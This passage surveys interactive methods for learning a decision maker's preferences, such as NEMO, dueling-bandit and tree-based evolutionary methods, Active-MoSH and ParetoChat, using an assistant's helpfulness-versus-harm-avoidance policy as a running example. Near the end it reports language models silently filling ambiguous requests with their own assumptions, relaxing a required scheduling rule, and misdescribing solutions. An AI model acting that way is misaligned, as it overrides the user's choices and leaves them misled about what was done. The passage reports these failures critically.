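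It also helps to ask what the person thinks they are trading. Ines, who considered it harmful when an assistant refused to give urgent medical advice, might reject any exchange of safety for helpfulness. She might still be willing to compare the harm from dangerous answers with the harm from refusals, because both affect safety. In that case, she would have rejected the first exchange because the developer had described the choice badly.

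The methods in this section differ in what happens when a person refuses to trade away any harm avoidance. Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg's method can't continue without a tradeoff rate. In STEM, the person can choose never to relax harm avoidance, which makes its current score a minimum. In NAUTILUS Navigator, the person can set the minimum themselves.

NAUTILUS may also lead people with sacred values to accept a sacrifice without noticing it. Someone who would have refused to move from P3 to P2 could still reach P2 from (20, 20), since harm avoidance rises from 20 to 30, 34 and finally 38. The shrinking range would show that a score of 50 had been available, but they might overlook this while both scores were improving. A developer could guard against this by showing P2 and P3 side by side before the final choice. That brings back the trade-off Miettinen and Ruiz wanted to avoid, but only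 once, and between two policies the developer could actually use.

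## Learning from comparisons while an evolutionary algorithm searches

A person can choose between two policies shown on the screen, such as P2 and P3, without stating a trade-off rate or target levels. Since the early 2000s, researchers in evolutionary optimization have built methods around such comparisons. The computer fits a *preference model*, an estimate of the person's value function or ranking, to the choices made so far. It then uses the model to decide which options to develop further, and later questions are about those options.

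### The loop

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions*, divide such a method into three modules. One searches, one questions the person, and one translates what the computer has learned into a form that the search can use. A session goes through these steps:

1. An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of options for many generations without any preferences.
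2. The computer shows the person a few members of the population and asks which they prefer.
3. It fits the preference model to all the answers so far.
4. The search resumes, and the model now influences which options survive.
5. After a set number of generations the computer asks again, until the person is satisfied or the computing budget runs out.

To evolve policies for an AI assistant, a developer could describe each policy by a list of settings, such as how readily the assistant refuses each kind of request. The algorithm would create each new policy by mixing the settings of two existing ones and changing a few at random. Testers would then score every new policy on helpfulness and harm avoidance.

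Researchers deliberately delay the first questions. Li, Lai and Yao (2022, *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*) repeat an argument from the designers of an earlier method that people can hardly judge options still far from the Pareto front. In an example from Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026, *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*), the algorithm runs for 1,000 generations before asking for two comparisons, then for another 100 before asking again.

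### How NSGA-II chooses survivors

Many of these methods modify NSGA-II, the algorithm behind R-NSGA-II. Like R-NSGA-II, it sorts the current population and the new options into layers, with the unbeaten options in the first, and fills the next generation one layer at a time. When a layer is too large to fit, ordinary NSGA-II keeps the options with the largest *crowding distance*,

$$c(x) = \sum_i \frac{f_i^{+}(x) - f_i^{-}(x)}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}$$

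where $f_i^{+}(x)$ and $f_i^{-}(x)$ are the next higher and next lower scores on objective $i$ within the layer. Options with the best or worst score on an objective have no neighbour on one side, so they get an infinite distance and always come first.

Suppose the group consists of the five policies and the sixth one from the first section, which scored (45, 45), and only three can survive. The sixth policy falls into the second layer because P3 beats it. The other five form the first layer, which is too large to keep whole. P1 and P5 have infinite crowding distances. P2 and P4 each get (40 + 30)/70 = 1, and P3 gets (32 + 32)/70 = 0.91. NSGA-II therefore keeps P1, P5 and either P2 or P4.

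This rule suits a developer who wants to represent the whole front. But the decision maker from the previous section prefers P2 to all the others, so at least two of the three places go to policies they don't want.

The simplest remedy keeps the layers but replaces the crowding distance with the preference model's prediction. If the model ranks P2, P3 and P4 highest, those three survive, and most of the next generation will resemble them. An option that another beats still falls into a lower layer, however highly the model ranks it.

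A preference model also helps when there are many objectives, because one option then rarely beats another on all of them. If two options have random, independent scores on $m$ objectives, the chance that one of them beats the other on every objective is $2^{1-m}$, which is 1 in 2 for two objectives, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten. Real objectives aren't independent, and conflict between them makes such wins even rarer.

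With many objectives, nearly the whole population can end up in the first layer. Crowding distance alone then determines which options survive, and it favours isolated options regardless of their quality. A preference model gives the algorithm another basis for choosing between unbeaten options. In tests by Quadt and colleagues, NSGA-II struggled to approach the front on problems with many objectives until it received the first answers.

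### Two answers that no weighted sum can fit

In 2003, Phelps and Köksalan published one of the first methods of this kind, which modeled the person's preferences as a weighted sum. The person compared pairs of options, and the computer used linear programming to find weights consistent with the answers.

Suppose the decision maker says that they prefer P2 to P1 and P2 to P5. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harm avoidance. The two answers require

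$$70w + 38(1-w) > 90w + 20(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w < 0.474$$

$$70w + 38(1-w) > 20w + 90(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.510$$

No weight satisfies both answers. A compromise weight of 0.49 contradicts both, because it ranks P2 below P1 and P5.

As with Zionts and Wallenius's method, the model is at fault, not the answers. P2 is an unsupported option, so anyone who likes it best will give answers that no weighted sum can fit as soon as they compare it with P1 and P5.

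### Polynomials and support vector machines

Deb, Sinha, Korhonen and Wallenius (2010) used a polynomial instead. Every few generations, the person ranks a small set of options that are well spread across the population. For two objectives, the value function is a product of two linear expressions,

$$V(x) = \big(f_1(x) + k_1 f_2(x) + l_1\big)\big(f_2(x) + k_2 f_1(x) + l_2\big)$$

and an optimizer looks for the numbers $k_1$, $k_2$, $l_1$ and $l_2$ that reproduce the ranking with the largest possible gaps between the options. If all four are zero, $V$ is simply helpfulness times harm avoidance. P2 and P4 then get 2,660, P3 gets 2,500, and P1 and P5 get 1,800. This fits both of the decision maker's answers, although it would take another answer to separate P2 from P4.

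Their algorithm uses the polynomial to change the layers themselves. The value of the person's second choice is a threshold, and any option above it counts as beating any option below it. To decide when to stop, the computer searches near the current favourite for an option to which the polynomial gives a clearly higher value, and ends the session if it can't find one. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that fitting the polynomial takes a lot of computation.

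Battiti and Passerini's BC-EMO, also from 2010, uses a *support vector machine*, a standard machine learning technique that looks for the widest possible gap between two groups. For each answer "$a_k$ over $b_k$", it requires

$$u(a_k) - u(b_k) \ge 1 - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

where $u$ is the value function and $\xi_k$ is the amount by which it fails to respect the answer. The computer minimizes the total of these failures together with a penalty for complicated functions. An inconsistent answer therefore raises the total but doesn't bring the session to a halt. BC-EMO replaces NSGA-II's crowding distance with $u$. In Battiti and Passerini's tests, as Li, Chen and colleagues summarize them, a few sessions were enough, but the person had to judge a relatively large number of options.

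### Keeping every function that fits

A few answers usually fit many different value functions, and picking one hides how much is still unknown about the person's preferences. *Robust ordinal regression* keeps all the functions that fit. Słowiński's *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning* describes it as a process that repeats until the person accepts a recommendation or decides to change the problem. The answers can come from comparisons between real or hypothetical options, or from the person's past decisions.

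In the most common version, the value function is *additive*. Each objective has its own curve $u_i$, and the value of an option is the sum of the curves' heights,

$$U(x) = \sum_i u_i\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The computer solves the following problem, in which the unknowns are the heights of the curves at the scores that occur:

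$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximize } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad & U(a) \ge U(b) + \varepsilon && \text{for every answer "}a\text{ over }b\text{"} \\ & u_i(s) \ge u_i(t) && \text{whenever } s > t \\ & u_i(\text{worst score}) = 0 && \text{for every objective} \\ & \textstyle\sum_i u_i(\text{best score}) = 1 \end{aligned}$$

The second line ensures that a higher score is never worse, and the last two fix the scale. All the constraints are linear, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive, at least one additive function is consistent with everything the person has said.

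Additive functions easily fit the two answers that no weighted sum can fit, because the largest $\varepsilon$ for those answers is 0.5. Two such functions are A, which makes the first points of harm avoidance especially valuable, and B, which does the same for the first points of helpfulness.

| Score | A: helpfulness | A: harm avoidance | B: helpfulness | B: harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
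| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under A, P2 gets 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, P3 gets 0.65, P4 gets 0.63, and P1 and P5 get 0.50 each. Under B, P3 gets 0.72, P4 gets 0.69, and P2 gets 0.66. Both functions are concave and consistent with both answers, but they rank different policies first.

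The computer can now compare options across all the compatible functions. An option is *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under every compatible function, and *possibly preferred* if it is at least as good under one or more of them. To test whether $a$ is necessarily preferred to $b$, the computer adds the constraint that $U(b)$ is greater than $U(a)$. If no compatible function satisfies it, $a$ is necessarily preferred. P2 is necessarily preferred to P1 and P5, so neither can be the best policy. P2, P3 and P4 are each best under some compatible function.

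Branke, Greco, Słowiński and Zielniewicz built this technique into NSGA-II and called the result NEMO. It has three versions:

- NEMO-0 picks one representative function and uses it in place of the crowding distance.
- NEMO-I replaces the Pareto test with necessary preference when it sorts options into layers.
- NEMO-II puts every option that is best under at least one compatible function into the first layer.

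In the example, NEMO-II's first layer would contain P2, P3 and P4, the three policies that ordinary NSGA-II was most likely to discard. Necessary preference can also remove new options that the Pareto test would keep. Suppose the search produces a policy with scores of (85, 20). P2 doesn't beat it on both values, because the new policy is more helpful. But P1 does at least as well on both, and the decision maker prefers P2 to P1, so every compatible function ranks the new policy below P2 and the decision maker never has to look at it.

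An additive function can't represent a preference in which the value of one score depends on another. The same researchers later replaced it with the *Choquet integral*, a formula that can, for example, give extra credit to options without any low scores. But a richer family of functions takes more answers to narrow down, and a single inconsistent answer can leave no function that fits all the answers. Quadt and colleagues left NEMO and similar methods out of their experiments partly because of this problem with inconsistent answers and partly because these methods assume that the person's real value function belongs to the chosen family.

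### Neural ranking

Li, Lai and Yao learn the value function with a small neural network. Its input is an option's scores and its output is a single value $u$. The probability that a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with $u$ in place of the reward. For each answer "$a$ over $b$", training tries to reduce

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}\right)$$

This penalty is 0.69 if the network gives both options the same value, 0.13 if it puts $a$ ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts $b$ ahead by 2. Developers fit reward models for language models in the same way, except that the input is a prompt and an answer.

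Li, Lai and Yao show how the network learns using four options with three objectives to minimize. The simulated person cares only about each option's worst (highest) score. The first option scores 0.167 on every objective. From the second option to the fourth, the first score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the other two fall from 0.15 to 0.05, so this person likes each option less than the one before. The network has no hidden layer, so it computes a weighted sum. Before training, it ranks the four options in reverse order. After training on three comparisons, it ranks them correctly, with values of 0.404, 0.221, −0.327 and −0.875.

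However, the trained weights are −2.846, 2.524 and 2.742. Lower scores are better on all three objectives, but the positive weights on the last two reward higher scores. The network made this mistake because, among these four options, high scores on the last two objectives always came with a low score on the first. An option with scores of (0.167, 0.2, 0.2) would get 0.578, more than any of the four, although the first of the four matches or beats it on every objective. NSGA-II's layers would still rank that first option higher if both were in the population. NEMO can't make this mistake because its constraints rule out curves that slope the wrong way.

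Li, Lai and Yao's settings also require a lot of work from people. Every 10 generations, a person has to compare every pair among 10 options, which makes 45 comparisons per session.

### Decision trees

A *decision tree* splits the options into regions with yes-or-no tests, such as whether helpfulness is at least 35. People can read it, which matters when they have to justify a decision. An early version, DT-EMOA, applied the tests to the differences between two options' scores. Quadt and colleagues object that this implicitly assumes a constant trade-off. The decision maker in the example would give up one point of harm avoidance for one of helpfulness at P3, where their trade-off rate is 0.5, but not at P2, where it is 1.5. The score differences are the same in both cases, so a tree that tests only differences predicts the same choice for both and is wrong about one.

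Quadt and colleagues' own method uses a tree from *DT-PBO* (2025) that tests the scores themselves. The computer chooses each test by how cleanly it separates winners from losers. For a possible test $s$ and $N$ comparisons, it calculates

$$S(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} Z_k(s)\right|$$

where $Z_k$ is 1 if the winner of comparison $k$ is above the threshold and the loser below it, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are on the same side.

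Suppose the decision maker gives a third answer, that they prefer P3 to P5. A helpfulness threshold of 35 puts P5 below and the other policies above. It separates the winner from the loser in two of the three comparisons, both times in the same direction, so $S$ is 2/3. A threshold of 80 separates only P2 from P1, so its $S$ is 1/3. The computer therefore splits at 35 first, though a harm avoidance threshold of 70 would have the same $S$. It discards the two comparisons that this split explains, then splits the remaining policies at 80 to explain the third. The most preferred region has helpfulness from 35 to 80 and contains P2, P3 and P4, the same three policies that remained under NEMO.

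Each region then gets an estimated value and a measure of uncertainty. When the search resumes, NSGA-II sorts options into layers as usual. If a layer has too many options to keep, the algorithm ranks them by the estimated value of their region and uses diversity only to choose within a region. It also stores a spread of options from the whole front, in case the person changes their mind.

### Choosing the next question

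A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so the computer's choice of which options to show matters. After the first two answers in the example, the decision maker could still compare eight pairs of policies. Only three of them, P2 with P3, P2 with P4 and P3 with P4, are between policies that could still be best. A pair chosen at random would more often than not be one of the other five, such as P1 with P5, both of which the decision maker has already passed over.

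A *greedy* rule, which always includes the current favourite, would do well here, but it can get stuck on an option that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Active learning* balances options with high predicted ratings against options whose ratings are uncertain, so it requires a model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Quadt and colleagues, for example, look for a pair in which the better option is likely to be very good. They add a bonus for a comparison within the most preferred region if its answer would help to divide that region further.

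Such rules are fairly uncommon. In Quadt and colleagues' table of 21 earlier methods, 8 choose questions at random, 4 choose them greedily and only 3 use active learning.

One of those three treats choosing questions as a *dueling bandits* problem, named after a gambler who pulls the levers of two slot machines at a time and learns only which one paid more. *DT-PBO* explains that such algorithms are usually used when every pair shown should itself be good, but that researchers can adapt them for when the only goal is to learn.

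Ordinary dueling bandit algorithms treat every option as a separate lever. With more than 100 options in a population, they need at least thousands of comparisons, according to Huang, Wang and Li, in *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits*. Their method, D-PBEMO, groups options with similar scores and treats each group as a lever:

1. The computer keeps a record of how often each group has won against each other group.
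2. It picks a group that could plausibly beat the most others, given the wins so far and the remaining uncertainty.
3. It picks a second group that might beat the first.
4. It draws one option at random from each group and asks the person to compare them.

The amount by which the groups shown during learning fall short of the best one grows with the square of the number of levers. Dividing 100 options into 10 groups reduces that square from 10,000 to 100. The method doesn't assume that the person has a value function, so it can handle someone who prefers P2 to P3, P3 to P4 and P4 to P2.

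After each session, D-PBEMO estimates where the person's favourite options lie and uses this estimate in place of NSGA-II's crowding distance. It stops asking when the estimate hardly changes between sessions, which took fewer than 10 sessions in the experiments. Most other methods stop after a preset number of sessions.

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of D-PBEMO against three other interactive methods, including Li, Lai and Yao's. The D-PBEMO versions had the best results in 77 of 96 comparisons. Performance fell when they replaced the grouping with an ordinary dueling bandit algorithm. The mathematical guarantee covers only the best group, not the best option within it, and assumes that everything in the best group beats everything outside it. If P2 shared a group with P1, that assumption would fail for the decision maker in the example.

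### Bounds as answers

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, which combines active learning with a different kind of answer, in which the person sets a *soft bound* and a *hard bound* for each objective, corresponding to an aspiration level and a reservation level. For example, a doctor planning radiotherapy might set a soft bound of 95 per cent for tumour coverage and a hard bound of 90 per cent.

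In each round the computer shows a few options, and the person moves one bound. The computer treats the move as a ranking of the options on the screen. Suppose it shows P2, P3 and P4, and the person raises the hard bound on helpfulness from 35 to 60. Only P2 meets the new bound, so the computer ranks it first. It then updates its estimates of the person's weights and bounds, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model extended to whole rankings.

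To choose what to show next, the computer collects many options that would be good under different plausible weights and bounds. It then cuts them down to a handful that still includes a good option for each set of weights. A separate component loosens one bound slightly and looks for a large improvement elsewhere, so that the person can see whether they have overlooked something.

In simulations, Active-MoSH approached the best option faster than pairwise comparison or ranking. This comparison somewhat favours Active-MoSH, because Chen and colleagues generated the simulated people's preferences from soft and hard bounds. Their other tests are more informative. Active-MoSH did significantly worse when the displayed options were chosen at random. The rival methods improved when they used Active-MoSH's rule for choosing options, even though people still gave them the same kinds of answers.

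Chen and colleagues also asked 21 people to choose a magazine cover from AI-generated images that varied in realism and colour. By the second round, people using Active-MoSH had seen better options than those using pairwise comparison or full rankings, though the difference was only marginally significant. They rated Active-MoSH as more expressive than pairwise comparison (4.25 versus 3.20 out of 5), but also as taking more mental effort (3.75 versus 2.75). Active-MoSH selected images by a different rule from the one the other methods shared, so the study can't show whether the type of answer or the choice of images helped people see better options sooner.

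### Testing a readable model

Quadt and colleagues compared their tree-based method with DT-EMOA and with PBO-R-NSGA-III, which uses active learning but has a preference model that people can't read. Programs answered the questions in place of people, using five types of value function. Each session had four rounds, with as many questions per round as there were objectives, so a problem with five objectives took 20 answers. The researchers used at most five objectives, citing evidence that people can't validly compare whole options on more than that.

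The table gives the number of cases in which the best option in the final population was significantly better or worse than the rival's. Each case combines a test problem with a type of value function.

| Objectives | Cases | Better than DT-EMOA | Worse than DT-EMOA | Better than PBO-R-NSGA-III | Worse than PBO-R-NSGA-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 71 | 1 | 42 | 10 |
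| 4 | 80 | 70 | 1 | 54 | 8 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 | 2 | 52 | 10 |

The tree-based method did less well on the average quality of the final population with five objectives, where it was significantly worse than DT-EMOA in 41 cases and worse than PBO-R-NSGA-III in 55. The method narrows the search more cautiously, which leaves more mediocre options in the population but makes it less likely to lose the best one.

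Narrowing the search made the results of all three methods worse. With four objectives, the tree-based method's best option was 7 per cent worse than the best from plain NSGA, which used no preferences. The best options from PBO-R-NSGA-III and DT-EMOA were 76 and 131 per cent worse. The comparison favours plain NSGA, because the researchers could calculate which of its options was best, while a real decision maker would have to find it among 96. Still, the result shows that a preference model can steer the search away from what the person wants, and that a few rounds of questions may not correct this.

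In a car design problem, the objectives were to minimize weight, deceleration in a crash and how far the cabin is crushed. After 12 answers, the tree's most preferred region covered designs in which the cabin is crushed by less than 0.07 metres, deceleration is below 8.33 and weight is at least 1,676 kilograms.

Quadt and colleagues explain that the last condition favors heavier cars, even though the aim is a light one, because allowing more weight makes it possible to reduce the other two objectives. The tree doesn't encode that lower weight is better, so it describes where the preferred cars are and not why anyone would want them. Similarly, after some sessions with the assistant, the tree might indicate that the decision maker prefers harm avoidance below 44, when they would gladly take more of it if it didn't reduce helpfulness. A developer who published that rule as a statement of someone's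 values would badly misrepresent them. Quadt and colleagues suggest building the direction of each objective into the tree, as NEMO does with its curves, and testing the method on real decision makers.

### What standard practice could borrow

RLHF annotators already make pairwise comparisons, the most common type of question in this field. Of the 21 methods in Quadt and colleagues' table, 12 use them. This suggests that AI developers have little to gain from changing only the form of the answer. It doesn't show that comparisons are the best way to question people, because the table covers only methods that avoid asking for numbers such as weights or targets.

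AI researchers could gain more from changing which options people see. Chen and colleagues improved pairwise comparison by selecting better options, without changing the question. AI researchers have begun to do this too. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) treats feedback collection as a dueling bandits problem in which the computer chooses a prompt and two answers. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects comparisons for direct preference optimization, a technique that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

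The timing of the questions also matters. In an evolutionary search, earlier answers shape the options in each new round of comparisons, so a person who favours P2 soon gets to compare policies close to it. In standard RLHF, the annotators usually finish before anyone knows which compromises the trained model can reach.

Finally, the preference model has to be able to represent the preferences people express. A reward model is a large neural network and far more flexible than a weighted sum of two scores, but many developers who score several values separately still add the scores with fixed weights. Two answers can be enough to show that this is wrong, if the developer asks for the right comparisons. If annotators only compare P1 with P5, their answers won't show that they would rather have P2, however many they give.

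## Letting people answer in ordinary language

Target levels, trade-off rates and NIMBUS's classes reveal more than a single comparison, but untrained people find them hard to supply. Many would rather say "that's too cautious, try something in between". Researchers have begun to use language models to turn such remarks into inputs for an optimizer.

### Translating a remark into a formula

In most of these systems, the language model picks a scalarization and sets its parameters, and a separate solver finds the option that scores best. Suppose the decision maker has seen P2 and P4 and asks for something between the last two. The language model looks up their scores, (70, 38) and (38, 70), and restricts the solver to policies that score between 38 and 70 on both values, excluding the two already seen. It weights both values equally because the decision maker didn't favour either. Only P3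 fits, so the solver returns it.

Some solvers don't accept limits like these. The language model can then average the weights that produced the two earlier options, but this may not work. Suppose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produced P1, and the reverse produced P5. The average is 0.5 on each value, but no weighted sum ranks any policy between P1 and P5 first, so the solver would return P1 or P5, the two policies the person wanted to avoid.

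Gökhan Ceyhan of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com describes a system of this kind in *ParetoChat*. It handles each message in four steps:

1. A language model decides whether the message asks for a new option, comments on the latest one, asks for a summary, or does several of these.
2. If the person wants a new option, the language model reads the request, the list of objectives and the history of the session. It then chooses a weighted sum, a reference point, a strict order of priority or another formula that the solver supports, sometimes with limits on the scores.
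3. The solver finds the best option under that formula. If the person has already seen it, the language model adjusts the formula and tries again, up to a maximum of three attempts.
4. The system shows the scores, explains how it translated the request, and asks for feedback.

In Ceyhan's example, a user looks for a delivery plan without knowing which 14 plans are available.

| Request | Translation | Cost (euros) | Delivery time (minutes) |
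|---|---|---|---|
| Balance both objectives equally | Weighted sum, 50% each | 9,000 | 36 |
| Improve delivery time to around 30 minutes | Reference point with a 30-minute target | 25,000 | 34 |
| The cost rose too much, so find something in between | Equal weights, limited to the region between the first two plans | 14,000 | 35 |

In the fourth round, the user saves the last plan and asks for a summary.

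The user had asked for about 30 minutes and got 34. A 30-minute plan existed but cost 100,000 euros. Ceyhan explains that ParetoChat didn't offer it because the user had started by asking for balance. The user would probably have rejected it, but they never found out that 30 minutes was possible or what it would cost.

### Testing ParetoChat against older methods

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with the reference point method and NIMBUS. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the decision maker and also powered ParetoChat. As the decision maker, it was given a user guide for each method but not its own value function. It requested options up to 15 times and received a score for each option it evaluated.

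Ceyhan tested the methods on four types of problem. Three involved choosing items under a weight limit, with two, three or four objectives, and the fourth involved dividing a set into groups, with two objectives. Ceyhan ran each method on each type 30 times with a linear value function and 30 times with a curved one that rewards improvement most where a score is poor. Each batch of 30 runs covered five instances of the problem and three sets of weights, with two runs for each combination.

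The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the four types of problem. The shortfall is how much less valuable the final choice is than the best option, as a percentage of the difference in value between the best and worst Pareto optimal options.

| Value function | Method | Options inspected | Shortfall (%) | Runs that found the best option (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NIMBUS | 10.5–17.8 | 0.3–6.4 | 42 |
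| Linear | Reference point | 9.5–19.5 | 0.4–2.8 | 47 |
| Linear | ParetoChat | 5.3–6.1 | 0.4–6.5 | 41 |
| Curved | NIMBUS | 10.6–20.9 | 0.1–2.5 | 38 |
| Curved | Reference point | 8.7–25.0 | 0.0–1.2 | 56 |
| Curved | ParetoChat | 5.4–6.6 | 0.7–3.4 | 29 |

ParetoChat's users had far fewer options to inspect, mainly because it returns one option per request, while the other two methods can return several. Its use of ordinary language had little to do with the difference, since all three methods took about six to nine requests per session. When the value function was linear, ParetoChat's results were competitive with those of the other methods, but when it was curved, ParetoChat had the largest average shortfall on every type of problem.

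Part of the weakness came from stopping early. Ceyhan repeated the linear tests with three and four objectives, telling the decision maker to complete at least 15 rounds. The decision maker then inspected about 11 options per session. With three objectives, the number of runs that found the best option rose from 1 to 9 out of 30, and the average shortfall dropped from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent. With four objectives, the number rose from 5 to 7, still half the reference point method's 14. Ceyhan doubts that real people would complete so many rounds.

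The simulation also can't test the main reason for using ordinary language, which is that many potential ParetoChat users would have trouble filling in a reference point. The simulated users are language models that have read a user guide, so they can do it fairly easily. The older methods might therefore do worse with real users than they did in the simulation.

### One request, two translations

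Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from Just Eat Takeaway.com's dispatch system, which assigns orders to couriers. The aim was to minimize pickup delays, delivery delays and the time couriers spend travelling to pickups. The company's software accepts only weights and strict priorities, so ParetoChat had to handle "between" by averaging weights.

This worked well in the first city. The user asked for the lowest delivery delay, then for the shortest pickup travel, and then for something between the two. The first solution had 144 minutes of total delivery delay and 381 minutes of pickup travel, the second had 368 and 286, and the third had 177 and 329.

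In the first city, ParetoChat translated "now minimize delivery delay" into a strict order of priority with delivery delay first. In the second city, it translated almost the same request into a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on delivery delay and 0.1 on each of the other objectives, which gave a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked for a further reduction and for the minimum achievable, but ParetoChat returned the same weights and solution. When the user asked again, it raised the weight on delivery delay to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

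The user then told ParetoChat to use the lexicographic method, which put delivery delay strictly first. Delivery delay stayed at 285 minutes, but pickup delay rose from 4 to 10 minutes, so this solution was worse than the previous one. This can happen because the dispatch software doesn't guarantee the best solution. The error caused only a few minutes of delay in this case, but to correct it the user had to know a technical term that ParetoChat was supposed to make unnecessary.

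### Systems that ask the questions

ParetoChat mostly responds to requests and keeps a record of the conversation instead of fitting a preference model. Other systems select questions and build a model from the answers.

Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, present PEBOL, which recommends things like films and restaurants from written descriptions. It asks yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time, such as whether the user is interested in films with patriotic themes. For each item, PEBOL keeps two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. After each answer, a language model estimates the probability $w$ that the item's description implies the preference that the user expressed. The update is

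$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + w, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - w)$$

and the estimated value of the item is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $w$ is 0.9 after the first answer, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.63. PEBOL then bases its next question on an item that has a high estimate or might still turn out to be good.

Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on simulated users who each liked one item out of 100. The score was 1 if that item came first in the recommendations, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to tenth place. After 10 questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, while the better of two language models used alone averaged 0.17. PEBOL's lead was much smaller for recipes, 0.17 to 0.16.

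Questions about one feature at a time work less well when values conflict, because the answers don't show what the decision maker would give up. Suppose the decision maker says yes to a helpful assistant and then yes to one that avoids harm. If $w$ is 0.9 and then 0.1 for P1, 0.1 and then 0.9 for P5, and 0.5 both times for P3, all three policies get an estimate of 0.5.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets people include trade-offs in their answers. In each round of the main tests, a language model asks two open questions, then uses everything the person has said so far to judge which option they would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates each option's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, learns from these judgments and allows for mistakes in them. The computer uses this model to choose which options to try next.

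A decision maker can settle many comparisons with one sentence. If they say that harm avoidance below 35 is unacceptable and that above 35 they mainly want helpfulness, the language model can rank the policies P2, P3, P4, P5, P1, which settles all 10 pairwise comparisons.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the language model's judgments were about 85 per cent accurate in the first round and over 90 per cent later. One message per round could work better than 8 to 16 direct comparisons, especially early on. In longer sessions, methods that used comparisons or exact scores caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it.

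However, the simulated person in these tests had a written description of its value function, so it could explain its preferences from the start. Messages from people who are still working out what they want would probably be less informative.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, train a language model to ask better questions. They take a written profile of someone's taste in films and delete one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. The model learns to ask the question that would restore each deleted piece, so it begins with broad topics such as genre before moving on to directors. The resulting text profile consists of questions and answers. People can easily read and correct it, but another system would have to interpret it before ranking options.

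Several rounds of conversation can work better than a single message, even one that tries to cover every preference. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play parents, principals and other people choosing start times for 10 schools in San Francisco. The simulated participants reached a schedule that was best for them in 65 per cent of full conversations, but in only 17 per cent of single exchanges. Asking them to share all their preferences in the first message raised the single-exchange rate to 26 per cent. In full conversations, participants who gave numbers succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and vague ones 57 per cent.

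### What real people leave out

All of these results come from simulated users. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) began with a diary study in which 64 employees of a technology company recorded the meetings they scheduled. For each meeting, participants wrote a request to an imaginary chat assistant, looked at times suggested by an ordinary calendar tool, and wrote down any preferences that came to mind.

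The first requests were often incomplete. Of 114 requests, 57 per cent didn't give the length of the meeting and 28 per cent didn't give a time frame, so a translator has to ask for the missing details or fill them in. When participants then saw suggested times, they expressed 211 preferences, many of which depended on things that weren't in their calendars, such as picking up a child. This supports showing people options before expecting them to state all their preferences.

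The heart transplant study also used real people's words, by having language models predict participants' choices from their explanations.

### How a translation can mislead

ParetoChat's instructions to the language model are to make "a reasonable assumption" when a request is ambiguous. Suppose the decision maker asks for the most helpful policy that is still reasonably safe. If the language model translates this as a harm avoidance score of at least 35, the solver returns P2. With a minimum of 45 it returns P3, and with 60 it returns P4. The language model has therefore made the choice that the developer wanted to ask the decision maker about. This is a particular concern in value alignment, because training has probably made the language model tend towards caution or permissiveness.

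In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models fill gaps without asking. They removed important facts from 100 descriptions of planning problems, such as whether a courier has to return to the starting point. Off-the-shelf models made between 0.42 and 0.71 unconfirmed assumptions per run. The study tested missing facts rather than people's values, but models that assume such facts may also assume what someone means by "reasonably safe".

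Users may also have no way to notice a mistake. In one of Drossman and colleagues' conversations, a language model that could write its own code offered to let some schools go without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the model exempted one school from the rule requiring a start time. In other conversations, the solver found a valid schedule, but the user reacted to the language model's description of a schedule the solver had never produced.

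A system can also give too much weight to a firmly worded remark. Lawless and colleagues built MeetMate, which turns each remark about a meeting into a rule and ranks the rules by priority. A higher rule always takes precedence over a lower one, and the language model can rank a rule by how the user worded the remark. Someone who says "I need a morning slot" might therefore get a higher-priority rule than someone who says "mornings would be nice", even if both are only trying out an idea. Users can ask for a different priority, but they can't see the list, and Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that the process is too opaque.

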